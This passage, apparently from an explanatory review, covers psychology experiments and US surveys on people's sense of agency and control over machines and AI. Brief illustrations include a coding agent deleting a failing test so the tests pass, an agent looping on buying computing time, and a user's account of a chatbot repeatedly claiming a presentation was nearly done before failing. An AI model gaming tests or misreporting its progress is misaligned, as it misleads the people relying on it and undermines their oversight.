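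Moving a square has no point, and the beep came between the instruction and the computer's response. The second study, which recruited 50 people, removed the beep and turned the task into a game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose points. This time binding appeared between the key press and the voice, but again not between the voice and the ghost's movement. At intervals, Didion and colleagues also asked participants how far they had caused the ghost to move. Whether they won or lost points, those who had just been choosing the direction mostly said they had caused it, and those who had only pressed the space bar mostly said they had not.

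So people could judge themselves the cause of something without showing any sign of the immediate feeling. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want users to take responsibility cannot rely on instinct and should build in moments for reflection. The judgements support this better than the timing results do. Because people misjudge long and short gaps differently, the analysis subtracted from each error the typical error for a gap of that length. The remaining errors normally average zero across all the gaps, so if one gap's average is below zero, another's must be above it. The results therefore show that binding was weaker for the final movement, but are less good evidence that it was absent. The final gap also began with the computer's voice, so the studies never measured how close together the key press and the movement seemed.

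Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense*, gave people a computer partner that could act on their behalf. A circle grew on the screen, and participants had to stop it before it turned red. The longer they waited, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if it turned red. They worked alone in some rounds and in others with "Bobby", a smiling face that could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program set to respond on 30% of trials, and only once the circle was nearly full size.

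The analysis included only trials on which participants had stopped the circle with their own key press. The press worked just as well with Bobby there, but among the 123 people analysed in the first experiment, the average rating of control fell from 69 out of 100 when working alone to 63 with Bobby. In the second experiment, with 102 people, it fell from 72 to 62. When Bobby only watched, the rating was 70, which was not reliably different from working alone. The possibility of Bobby acting seems to have been enough to lower people's sense of control over something they had done themselves.

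Binding showed the opposite pattern and was stronger with Bobby. On average, people in the first experiment judged the gap between a tone at their key press and the circle's change of colour to be 98% of its true length when alone and 91% with Bobby. In the second experiment the figures were 89% and 84%. Le and colleagues suggest that people who could have left the job to Bobby made more of a choice when they acted, and that choice strengthens binding. The effect was small, though, and when Bobby only watched in the second experiment the figure was 87%, which did not differ clearly from either of the other two. There is therefore good evidence that the effect on ratings depended on Bobby being able to act, but only weak evidence that the effect on binding did.

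Le and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which working with a robot lowered people's ratings of control but working with a mechanical pump did not. This suggests that people react to a machine that seems to act for reasons of its own. If so, ten AI agents that write messages and explain their choices might reduce felt control more than ten ordinary programs doing the same work. But people in the first experiment who were more inclined to see machines as humanlike did not respond to Bobby differently from other participants.

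### When the machine moves first

An action that starts before a person has begun to move ought not to feel like their own. Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) tested this in *Preemptive Action* with twelve participants, who wore electrodes on their forearms and had to tap a target as soon as it appeared on a touchscreen. Without help, they took about 267 milliseconds. A pulse of current made the finger tap involuntarily, at a moment that varied from trial to trial. After each tap, participants rated it from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

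When the current made them up to 80 milliseconds faster than usual, the average rating was 5.1. At 160 milliseconds faster, it was 1.9. Kasahara and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the ratings, which can be written as

A = 1 / (1 + e^(k(g − g₀)))

Here A is the sense of agency on a scale from 0 to 1, g is the number of milliseconds gained, g₀ is the gain at which A falls to one half, and k sets how steeply it falls. With their estimates of 77.6 for g₀ and 0.017 for k, A is about 0.79 with no gain and 0.20 with a gain of 160 milliseconds. The curve does not show the large differences between people. Some switched sharply from "I did it" to "I did not", and others were often unsure.

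Kasahara and colleagues suggest that people become aware of an intention only after about 200 milliseconds, which leaves time for a machine to act first while the person still feels that they acted. In a second experiment, with 12 new participants, they timed the current so that the finger tapped about 80 milliseconds sooner than it would have unaided. People felt more agency than when the current came as soon as the target appeared, but less than when they tapped for themselves. When they relaxed and let the current move the finger, the average agency rating was only 1.1, so the timing preserved a sense of agency only if they also meant to tap.

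This task allowed only one action, so the machine could hardly go wrong. In *Myo Action*, Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) added a decision by asking 12 participants to tap at a green light and keep still at a red one. Current timed in advance, as in the earlier experiments, moved the finger whichever light appeared. Participants could rarely resist it, so they responded correctly on only about half the trials. They noticed this real loss of control, rating their control at 3.5 out of 7 when they had meant to tap and 1.5 when they had not.

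Tanaka and colleagues compared this with a device that waited for electrical activity in the person's own muscle and only then added current, which moves a finger faster than the muscle can by itself. In a simple reaction test, the device saved about 23 milliseconds. In the test with two lights, ratings of control rose to 5.3 for green and 6.1 for red, and people responded correctly 89% of the time. A machine can act faster than people without making them feel overridden, provided that it speeds up something they have already decided to do. That condition is difficult for a coding agent to meet, because the engineer has never thought of most of the commands it runs overnight and so has made no decision for it to speed up.

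### Does binding measure agency at all?

Some critics think binding has little to do with agency and arises whenever people believe one event caused another. Buehner (2012) found in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* that mechanical causes produce it too. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Causation Warps Our Perception of Time*, people expected an event about equally early whether they or a machine had caused it, and earlier than people who had seen no cause.

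In 2019, Suzuki and colleagues tested this further in virtual reality. Participants pressed a button that produced a tone, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw the button go down by itself. Binding was about as strong for the watched hand as for their own press. But participants reported feeling more agency over their own presses, a difference that did not show up in the timing measure.

Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, defend the measure. When short and long gaps come in random order, people's estimates drift towards the average, which could hide a real difference. They repeated the experiment with 26 people and grouped gaps of the same length together. The average estimate was 271 milliseconds for people's own presses, 308 when the button moved by itself and 335 for the watched hand. They could not reproduce the original result when they put the gaps in random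 order, or when they later copied the original experiment directly. Since the button caused the tone in every condition, causation alone does not easily explain why people's own presses gave the shortest estimates.

Critics can still reply that people may simply be surer of a cause when they are the cause. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* treats judged causation as central to binding in this way, and *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that when researchers find an effect of intention at all, it is small. On current evidence, causation probably produces much of the binding effect, with intention sometimes adding to it. To isolate intention's contribution, an experiment needs a comparison in which the same events happen without the person acting. Le and colleagues included one, but Didion and colleagues did not.

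If binding mainly reflects causation, the results with Bobby are easier to explain. People may have been surer than ever that their key press stopped the circle, yet felt less in charge of a game that Bobby could also play. Le and colleagues favour a similar view, in which binding reflects the sense of causing an event and ratings reflect the sense of being in control. In any case, the two measures moved together in the flight task but diverged with Bobby, and in the ghost game only the judgements responded to people's choice of direction. Binding is therefore a poor substitute for asking people how much control they feel they have. The dispute about binding does not affect the ratings in any of these experiments.

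### From two seconds to a night's work

Most of these samples are small. The flight task had 13 participants, and each electrode experiment had 12. The differences in their ratings were still large enough to detect, but the groups were too small to show how much people in general vary. Le and colleagues tested many more people and found smaller effects. Their participants and those of Didion and colleagues worked online, mostly for small stakes such as points, and nobody could check that they were paying attention.

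The time scale is a bigger problem. The longest gap participants judged was 2.25 seconds, and an overnight run lasts perhaps 10,000 times as long. People may not have an immediate feeling of agency over such a long gap, so the experiments' findings about judgements are more likely to carry over than those about timing. The machines were also far simpler than an AI agent. None could pursue a goal through many steps or do something its user had never imagined, and Didion and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for personal agents or for systems whose actions have serious consequences.

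With those reservations, the ratings suggest that if the engineer wrote detailed instructions and finds a working program at breakfast, he or she will probably feel like its author, even without knowing how the agents produced it. That feeling should be weaker if the instructions were vague, the program failed, or the engineer knows that any of ten agents might have stepped in.

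## Experiments in which people misjudge how much control they have

People's ratings show how much control they feel they have. To check whether those ratings are accurate, researchers need to know how much control people actually have, and they can be most certain of this when they have built the device themselves. Many of these experiments therefore use a very simple device, such as a button and a light.

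### How much difference an action makes

The usual measure of actual control in such experiments is contingency, written ΔP ("delta P"). Msetfi, Kornbrot and colleagues (2015), in *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning*, define it as

ΔP = p(outcome | action) − p(outcome | no action)

The contingency between an action and an outcome is the probability of the outcome when someone acts, minus its probability when they don't. It is 1 if the outcome happens whenever the person acts and never otherwise, 0 if acting makes no difference, and −1 if the outcome happens whenever the person doesn't act and never when they do.

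Suppose someone has 40 chances to press a button, presses it on 20 of them and leaves it alone on the other 20.

| | Light comes on | Light stays off | Probability of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Presses** | 15 | 5 | 0.75 |
| **Does not press** | 15 | 5 | 0.75 |

Here ΔP is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, because the light comes on three times out of four whether or not the person presses.

A person who reviews an AI system's decisions may have only slightly more control. If 5 decisions in 100 are wrong without review and 4 in 100 are wrong with it, the probability of a correct decision rises from 0.95 to 0.96, so ΔP, which measures how far an outcome depends on an action, is 0.01. The reviewer sees 96 decisions in 100 turn out well and may feel in control of their quality, although 95 would have turned out well without review. The review may still be worthwhile, because ΔP doesn't measure how much the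 outcome matters. Over 10,000 decisions, review prevents 100 errors, a fifth of the total, which matters a great deal if each error is a wrong diagnosis.

Neither person can easily work out their own ΔP. Someone who presses the button every time never fills in the second row of the table, and a reviewer who checks every decision has no unchecked ones for comparison. Small differences are also hard to distinguish from chance variation. The reviewer would need about 3,400 checked decisions and 3,400 unchecked ones before a difference of one percentage point was twice its standard error (the typical size of chance variation in that difference).

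### Mistaking frequent success for control

Msetfi and colleagues asked volunteers to try to make a computer ping by pressing the space bar. The ping came 75% of the time in one condition and 25% in another, whether or not they pressed. After 40 rounds of each, they rated their control from −100 (totally preventing the ping) to 100 (total control), where the correct rating was zero in both conditions. In the larger of the two experiments that compared these conditions, with 324 people, ratings were clearly higher when the ping was frequent. Earlier researchers had found the same thing many times. It is one form of the illusion of control, which means overestimating one's influence on an outcome.

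The averages don't show how widely people's ratings varied. In the smaller experiment, with 127 people, the median rating for the frequent ping was 3, which is almost exactly right. But the higher half of the ratings averaged 43, and the lower half averaged −13, as if pressing had made the ping slightly less likely. In the larger experiment, the median was 13.5.

Some of these people may have reported accurately what they saw. Each ping was a separate random draw, so with 20 presses and 20 rounds without a press, the two ping rates would typically differ by about 14 percentage points in either direction by chance alone. But chance cannot explain why people gave higher ratings when the ping was frequent, because this variation is the same size at a ping rate of 25% as at 75%.

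In the best-known experiments of this kind, Alloy and Abramson (1979) asked students how much control a button gave them over a green light. Students who were not depressed overestimated their control when the light came on often or when they wanted it to. Mildly depressed students judged more accurately. Psychologists call this "depressive realism", and if it held generally, people who feel helpless about AI might be seeing their position more clearly than others.

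The evidence that depressed people judge their control more accurately is now weak. Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic* describes a 2022 replication by Dev and colleagues with 246 online participants and 134 students. Some participants had no control over a light, which came on in either a quarter or three quarters of the rounds, while others had some control. People with more depressive symptoms did not judge their control more accurately, and in the online group they overestimated it more. A critic quoted in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* objected that the team had repeated only the second of the four original experiments, the one with the least robust results.

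Other studies give the theory little support. *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* cites a 2012 review of earlier experiments, in which the average effect was only 0.07 of a standard deviation. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* did find a difference, but it only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with few symptoms of depression rated their control at 14.9 on average, and people with more symptoms rated theirs at 1.2.

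Even where the effect appears, the people who were not depressed may have been right. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* notes that in one set of experiments the effect appeared only when the light was frequent and the waits between rounds were long. Nobody could press during a wait, and the light never came on. If someone counts 20 waits as rounds without a press, the light has come on in 15 of 40 such rounds, or 37.5%. ΔP is then 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375, so reporting some control is no longer a mistake.

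Another reason, suggested in *Illusions of causality*, is that depressed people tend to be more passive. People who press less see more of what happens when they don't press, so they can judge ΔP better without any special insight. By the same reasoning, an engineer who sometimes lets a coding agent's low-risk work through unchecked, and later counts the faults, learns more about the value of checking than one who checks every command.

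### Choosing a lottery ticket

The phrase "illusion of control" comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes her best-known experiment, published in 1975, in which office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, each with a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven people chose their ticket and 26 received one from the experimenter. Shortly before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for an average of $8.67, compared with $1.96 for the others.

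In another of Langer's experiments, people learned the three numbers on their lottery ticket either over several days or all at once. They could then swap it for a ticket in another lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. A feeling of involvement seems to have led some people to turn down a better chance of winning.

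But people can hold on to a ticket because they like the player in the picture, or dread how they would feel if they gave it up and it won, without thinking that it is more likely to win. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) tested the effect of choice in 17 experiments with 10,825 people, registering their plans in advance. In the first nine, which used lotteries and chocolates, people who chose an option were no more confident, and bet no more, than people who were given one at random.

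The tenth experiment tested whether the size of people's bets would reflect a real difference in control. Participants received 50 cents and could bet any part of it on a number from 1 to 6. When every number had a 35% chance of winning, people bet 18 cents on average whether or not they had chosen the number. When the chances ranged from 10% for the number 1 to 60% for the number 6, choosing gave people real control, and those who chose bet 25 cents while the others bet 20.

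A small effect did appear when Klusowski and colleagues hid a prize in one of several identical boxes and asked people for probabilities. With three boxes, people gave their own box a 35.6% chance if they had chosen it and a 32.1% chance if they had not. About three quarters gave the correct answer of one in three. The rest seem to have had a favourite box from the start. If someone believes that the middle box is luckier, they will pick it when they can, and then rate their own box highly. Two final experiments collected ratings before and after people chose, and the results supported the explanation that the false belief led to the choice rather than resulting from it.

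Clark and Wohl accept this result but doubt that it refutes Langer, since real gamblers do hold such beliefs and pick birthdays or avoid runs like 1-2-3-4-5-6. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a blog post, cites four earlier replication attempts, published in 1995, and concludes that the effect is less robust than Langer's paper implied. The evidence from the ping experiments is stronger than that from the lottery tickets. Choice alone seems to add little to people's sense of control, but frequent success adds a good deal.

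### Settings that do nothing, and algorithms that give way a little

Some slot machines have a button that stops the reels. The button cannot change the result, which is fixed by the time the reels are spinning, but Clark and Wohl note that many gamblers who use it have a strong sense that they caused a win. They also describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can cause anxiety. Patients who had a dial that supposedly reduced the gas panicked less, although the dial did nothing.

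Users cannot check the effects of many software settings. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, studied settings for social media feeds through interviews and an online experiment. People were more satisfied with their feed when it came with settings, whether or not these worked. When the feed did not match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves, even if the setting worked at random, which suggests they still believed that the right setting would have worked.

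The effect on satisfaction was weaker in a larger test. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, gave 762 American adults a Twitter feed to browse for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical slider that only shuffled them, and others had a button that swapped the first two threads or no setting. The largest difference in average satisfaction between any two groups was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about one point in the 2018 study.

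Only 28% of those with the fake slider used it. Hsu and colleagues estimate that using it raised the chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and the working slider did no better. This small effect is uncertain because people chose whether to use the slider, and those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the analysis missed.

Hsu and colleagues suggest that the earlier slider may not have been a true placebo. In the 2018 study, people saw ten posts at a time, so moving the slider gave them posts they would not otherwise have seen. In the new study, they could see more by scrolling. If people wanted something new to read, the earlier random slider did give them some control, although not the kind its label described.

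People can also have real but limited control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) starts from the finding that people often abandon a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecasts better than they do. In three studies, participants earned money for accurate forecasts and could use either their own forecasts or those of an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even if only very slightly.

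These people also forecast more accurately as a result. They may have overvalued the adjustment, but it led them to use a tool that helped them reach their goal, so it increased their actual control by Chin and colleagues' definition. They benefited because the algorithm forecast better than they did. The same small adjustment could make people comfortable with an algorithm that forecasts worse than they do, and these studies give no reason to think they would notice.

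### Explanations and steering options

An explanation gives people no direct control over a system, but it can show them when to step in if it helps them tell good answers from bad ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether they were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent.

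Explanations can improve decisions without improving oversight if they make people accept more of a model's answers, right or wrong. In a hypothetical test where each question has two possible answers, suppose people accept 70% of the model's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and explanations raise both figures by ten percentage points. If the model is right more than half the time, people make more correct decisions, but they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

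| Model's accuracy | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **80%** | 66% | 72% |
| **50%** | 60% | 60% |
| **30%** | 56% | 52% |

Explanations make people defer to a model more, so people do better when the model is accurate and worse when it is poor. A company that tests explanations only on questions its model handles well could therefore conclude that they help people catch errors, when they have only made people more trusting.

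Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, built a tool at Google DeepMind that lets people steer an image, story or video before it is made. The tool asks clarifying questions and shows its assumptions. Eight colleagues used it for 30 minutes and rated its effects from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), with 3 meaning no change. Ratings averaged 4.1 for sense of agency and 3.9 for sense of control, but only 3.2 for sense of ownership. All eight said that the clarifying questions gave them more agency than their usual AI tools did.

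One participant, who had chosen among options at every step, was unsure at the end whether the result was what they had originally wanted. This is a failure of actual control only if the goal was to realise an existing idea rather than to find one. Wang and Pushkarna measured only how much agency people felt, had no comparison group, and present their results as exploratory. Their study is a reason to run a larger experiment that also measures how closely the finished work matches what people asked for beforehand.

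### Machines that seem to have a will

People can also underestimate their control, and opacity may contribute by making a machine seem to have purposes of its own. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) proposed that people attribute minds to things partly because they want to understand and master their surroundings. People credited computers, gadgets and robots with more humanlike qualities when the machines seemed unpredictable, or when people had more to gain from predicting them. Brain scans showed activity similar to when people think about other people's minds. In a final study, people who thought of something as humanlike found it more predictable and easier to understand.

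Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test and the engineer cannot trace why. "It wanted the tests to pass" is a good short description, and may predict what the agent will do next better than anything the engineer could learn from its weights. But if the engineer takes it to mean that the agent has a settled aim and will resist correction, they may stop looking for the vague instruction that led to the deletion, even though they could still change that instruction. The agent's opacity would then have made the engineer feel less in control than they were. Something similar may happen when people read posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as evidence of what the agents want.

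Waytz and colleagues tested only the first part of this argument. They measured how much mind people saw in a machine, not how much control people felt over it. Le and colleagues found that a tendency to see machines as humanlike made no difference to how people responded to a computer partner, which counts somewhat against the second part. Unlike the gadgets of 2010, language models write like people even when they behave predictably, so unpredictability can be only one reason they seem to have minds.

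What people are told about a machine also affects who they think controls it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality*, had 24 people interview four virtual figures after telling them whether a person or a computer controlled each one. In two of the interviews, control secretly changed hands after the second of five questions. Participants later watched recordings, knowing that a switch was possible, and moved a slider to show who they thought was in control at each moment. Their judgements mostly matched what they had been told at the start and showed no sign of changing after a switch. The computer's answers were recordings of the same experimenter who controlled the figures live, so participants had little difference to notice. Still, someone who has heard that an AI system acts on its own, or that a person is always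 in charge of it, may keep believing this after it stops being true.

One theory is that people who feel a lack of control see patterns that aren't there. In *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (2008), Whitson and Galinsky made some participants feel this way, for instance by giving them feedback on a puzzle that was unrelated to their answers. These participants were more likely than others to see objects in grainy pictures that contained none, and more likely to suspect conspiracies. If this effect were reliable, people who feel helpless about AI might see hidden intentions in it just because they feel helpless.

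Later researchers have mostly failed to find the effect. In *Experimental Manipulations of Personal Control Do Not Increase Illusory Pattern Perception*, Van Elk and Lodder (2018) tried several ways of lowering people's sense of control and found that this did not make them see more illusory patterns. Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020) combined many studies and found little evidence that losing control makes people believe in conspiracies. People who feel helpless in daily life may still be more likely to hold such beliefs, but these experiments give no good reason to think that helplessness causes them. The theory that unpredictable machines seem more likely to have minds does not depend on this effect, because it concerns how the machine behaves and not a general feeling of helplessness.

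### Why a visible lever matters

Most experiments on the illusion of control ask people to judge their control over an outcome they can't affect, so any errors are usually overestimates. In a thesis on depression, Cobbs varied the amount of control and found that people overestimated it when it was low and underestimated it when it was high. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) found the same pattern. People who are unsure seem to give answers nearer the middle. For example, if someone always judged their control to be 0.2 + 0.5·ΔP, where ΔP is their actual control, they would overestimate it whenever ΔP was below 0.4 and underestimate it whenever ΔP was above 0.4.

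Having a visible button affects which evidence people see. Someone who presses it every time sees only how often the light comes on after a press. If it usually does, they may mistake that rate for how much they control the light. Someone who has no button, or doesn't know about it, sees only how often the light comes on without a press. They may conclude that nothing depends on what they do, even if pressing would have changed the result. A reviewer with an "approve" button and a system that is usually right is likely to make the first error, and a citizen who has never tried to influence how companies build AI is likely to make the second.

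This explanation fits the experiments, but none of them tested it directly by giving one group a visible lever and another group a hidden lever with the same effect. Hsu and colleagues came closest. In their main study, people who had a slider but did not use it felt no more in control than people without one. In follow-up tests with 123 Twitter users, people with an unused slider did feel more in control, but they were no more satisfied. A lever probably has to look useful, and perhaps be used, before it changes how people feel.

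The controls that people notice are not always the most effective. An engineer who stays up to approve an AI agent's 300 commands acts 300 times and sees most of them succeed. A spending limit requires no action from the engineer during the night and often has no visible effect. Yet the limit will stop an agent that starts buying computing time in a loop, while an engineer who has approved the last 299 commands may well approve the next.

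## Surveys of who feels without control, and over what

Pollsters can only record how much control people think they have over AI. Unlike experimenters who build their own devices, they don't know how much control people actually have. But they can survey a representative sample of a whole country, and they can ask about AI itself. Survey questions also refer to different levels of control. Some pollsters ask whether people have a say in the AI that affects their own lives, others ask about the direction of the technology as a whole, and researchers studying chatbot users ask how well people can steer the chatbot. The same person can therefore truthfully answer "a lot" to one question and "none" to another.

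### Control over AI in one's own life

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) covers control most directly. In June 2025, Pew surveyed 5,023 US adults recruited by random sampling of home addresses. Asked how much control they had over whether AI is used in their lives, 57% said not too much or none, 30% said some, and 13% said a great deal or quite a bit. In a separate question, 61% said they would like more control over how AI is used in their lives.

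Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked the public and AI experts the same questions. The public sample was 5,410 adults surveyed in August 2024. The experts were 1,013 people in the US who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences, according to the news story *Americans see lots of reasons to worry about AI, Pew survey finds*. The survey closest to a 2026 repeat is *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026), which asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 how much say they had over whether a healthcare provider uses AI in their care.

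| | Public, 2024 | AI experts | Public, 2025 | Public, 2026, healthcare only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Little or no control (or say)** | 59% | 46% | 57% | 53% |
| **A great deal or quite a bit** | 14% | 23% | 13% | 17% |
| **Want more** | 55% | 57% | 61% | 63% |
| **Comfortable with what they have** | 19% | 38% | 17% | 21% |
| **Not sure whether they want more** | 26% | 4% | 21% | 16% |

Between 2024 and 2025, the share of the public who wanted more control rose by six points, while the share who were unsure fell by five. So much of the rise may come from unsure people making up their minds rather than satisfied people becoming dissatisfied. The 2026 figures don't continue this trend, because they cover only healthcare and 14% of people said they were unsure how much say they had.

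Nearly half the experts reported little or no control, only 13 points fewer than the public. This suggests that people don't feel powerless mainly because they don't understand AI. Even the 13-point gap may not be due to experts' knowledge, since they probably also differ from the public in income and education. A simpler explanation is that the question asked about control over whether AI is used, which expertise doesn't provide. An AI researcher who applies for a loan has no more say than anyone else in whether the bank uses AI to assess the application. Experts in private companies and in universities were almost equally likely to report little or no control (46% and 47%).

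Experts may also have counted more systems as AI when they answered. Of the experts surveyed, 79% thought people in the US interact with AI several times a day or more, but only 27% of the public thought they did so themselves. Someone who counts spam filters and search rankings can think of more AI that they never agreed to.

In the healthcare survey, 46% of people did not know whether their providers had ever used AI in their care. Patients can hardly refuse AI they haven't been told about, so many of those who feel they have little say are probably right. This is the simplest kind of opacity, and disclosure can remedy it; 72% said it was extremely or very important that providers tell them about it. But disclosure alone would not give patients a say, since a clinic could still refuse to turn the AI off.

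Some of the variation in felt control probably has little to do with actual control. White adults were much more likely to report little or no say (60%) than Black (43%), Asian (42%) or Hispanic (40%) adults. There is no obvious reason to think that clinics give white patients less say, so these groups may differ in what they expect or how they interpret the question.

### Control over where the technology goes

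Polls about AI as a whole rarely ask directly whether anyone controls it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Associated Press-NORC Center, which polled 2,140 adults in late September. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said it was developing at about the right speed, and 8% said "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

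Neither result shows that people think control has been lost. People can think AI is moving too fast and still believe it can be controlled. They may want the government to keep AI under human control because they fear it is slipping away, or because they think it is under control now and want it to stay that way. One person interviewed for the article, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, did describe a lack of control over AI: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." This is close to true of one man's influence, and would remain so even if Congress put the whole industry under strict supervision.

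The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026. In the poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Asked about slowing down AI development, 55% said it would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. People who say companies should do more presumably think companies could, so their complaint may be that someone has control and uses it badly.

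An earlier Reuters/Ipsos poll came closer to asking about lost control. Futurism reports that 67% of the more than 4,400 adults surveyed in August 2025 believed AI would have consequences beyond our control. Futurism does not give the exact wording, and the phrase is broad. Cars also had consequences beyond their makers' control, such as suburbs and traffic jams, although drivers could steer and stop each car. "Our" could mean humanity, Americans or ordinary people.

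More specific questions show that people have different fears about losing control. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, and 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, which could happen even if AI always obeyed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, a fear someone can have without ever using AI.

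The best evidence that people feel nobody is in control may come from combining two surveys. In one, about 80% thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the other, *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The two shares add up to 147%, so if both applied to the same group, at least 47% would hold both views. This figure is approximate because the surveys were seven months apart and asked different people. Still, it suggests that close to half of Americans, and perhaps more, want the government to keep AI under human control but doubt that it can regulate AI well.

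### Control while using a chatbot

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 chatbot users, two thirds of whom used one every day. On scales from 1 to 5, their satisfaction averaged 4.22 and their sense of control averaged 3.33.

On average, people rated their satisfaction 0.88 points higher than their control. Pyae expresses this gap as d = 0.72, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences (about 1.22), a measure of how much they varied from person to person. If the differences followed a bell curve, about three in four people would have rated their satisfaction higher than their control.

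The statistic counts a point of satisfaction as equal to a point of control, which may be wrong. People might readily give 4 out of 5 for satisfaction but give the same score for control only when they feel almost completely in control. The correlation avoids this problem because it depends only on whether people who give higher ratings on one scale also do so on the other. It was 0.32, so differences in satisfaction account for only about 10% of the variation in felt control. Satisfied users felt somewhat more in control, just as people in the laboratory felt more in control when they hit a target. But many people evidently got what they wanted without feeling that they had guided the chatbot to it.

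Checking a chatbot's answers was barely correlated with feeling in control (0.06), but users who were comfortable telling the chatbot it was wrong did feel more in control (0.30). This difference makes sense because checking is only the sensing part of the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Pyae suggests that people would feel more in control if their corrections lasted, and some participants asked for a chatbot that would not repeat mistakes they had corrected. However, the survey did not measure whether corrections lasted, and it measured control with only one question. Most participants were students, recruited from online communities interested in technology, so the averages may not hold for other users.

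For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore in 2025, visiting them at home or at work for about two hours each. People most often said that AI had made them more able to shape their lives. A parent in Singapore had used it to learn about support services for an autistic son and could now judge whether clinicians were worth their fees. "I no longer feel that I'm out of control," the parent said.

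But Beacock and colleagues asked about people's capacity to act in the world, while Pyae asked about control over the chatbot. The two can differ widely, as they did for a business owner called Rhonda (a pseudonym). A chatbot promised her a presentation for investors, repeatedly said it was nearly done, and failed ten hours before the meeting. She had to make the presentation herself, but she kept using the chatbot because she believed it had helped her in larger ways, including leaving a religious cult. She had little control over the chatbot that night but felt it gave her more control over her life. Chin and colleagues draw the same distinction between control over a machine and control over one's goals.

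It is harder to say whether Rhonda really gained control. One participant used AI to work out how to fix a door, and that result is easy to verify. Another credited AI with reversing her prediabetes, but the researchers could not know what would have happened without it. They warn that some of the gains may be illusory, or may come with a loss of skills that people will need later. They also recruited only daily users, and people whom AI had not helped would probably have stopped using it. Google, which sells a chatbot and employs several of the researchers, funded the research.

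The gains rarely extended to society. An actor in Germany described feeling powerless over AI's social effects: "I can't stop it. It's just going to happen." Most participants were sceptical about what AI would do to society but did not plan to change how they used it.

### Why uncontrollable risks seem worse

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied why the public and experts disagree about which technologies are dangerous. From the 1970s they asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new each one was and whether those exposed to it could control the risk. They averaged the ratings for each hazard and found two main groups of qualities that tended to go together. Slovic called the first "dread risk", which combines a feeling of dread with a lack of control, possible catastrophe, deadly consequences and an unfair division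 of risks and benefits. The second, "unknown risk", describes hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science or slow to show their effects.

The more dread a hazard evoked, the riskier people judged it to be and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Unfamiliarity mattered less. In one study, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League's members ranked them 22nd. The experts' rankings followed the number of deaths more closely.

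Uncontrollable hazards tended to be deadly and potentially catastrophic, so it's unclear from the ratings which of these qualities makes a risk frightening. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that averaging the ratings made the theory look stronger than it was. He estimated that it explained only about a fifth of the variation in how risky individual people judged a hazard to be.

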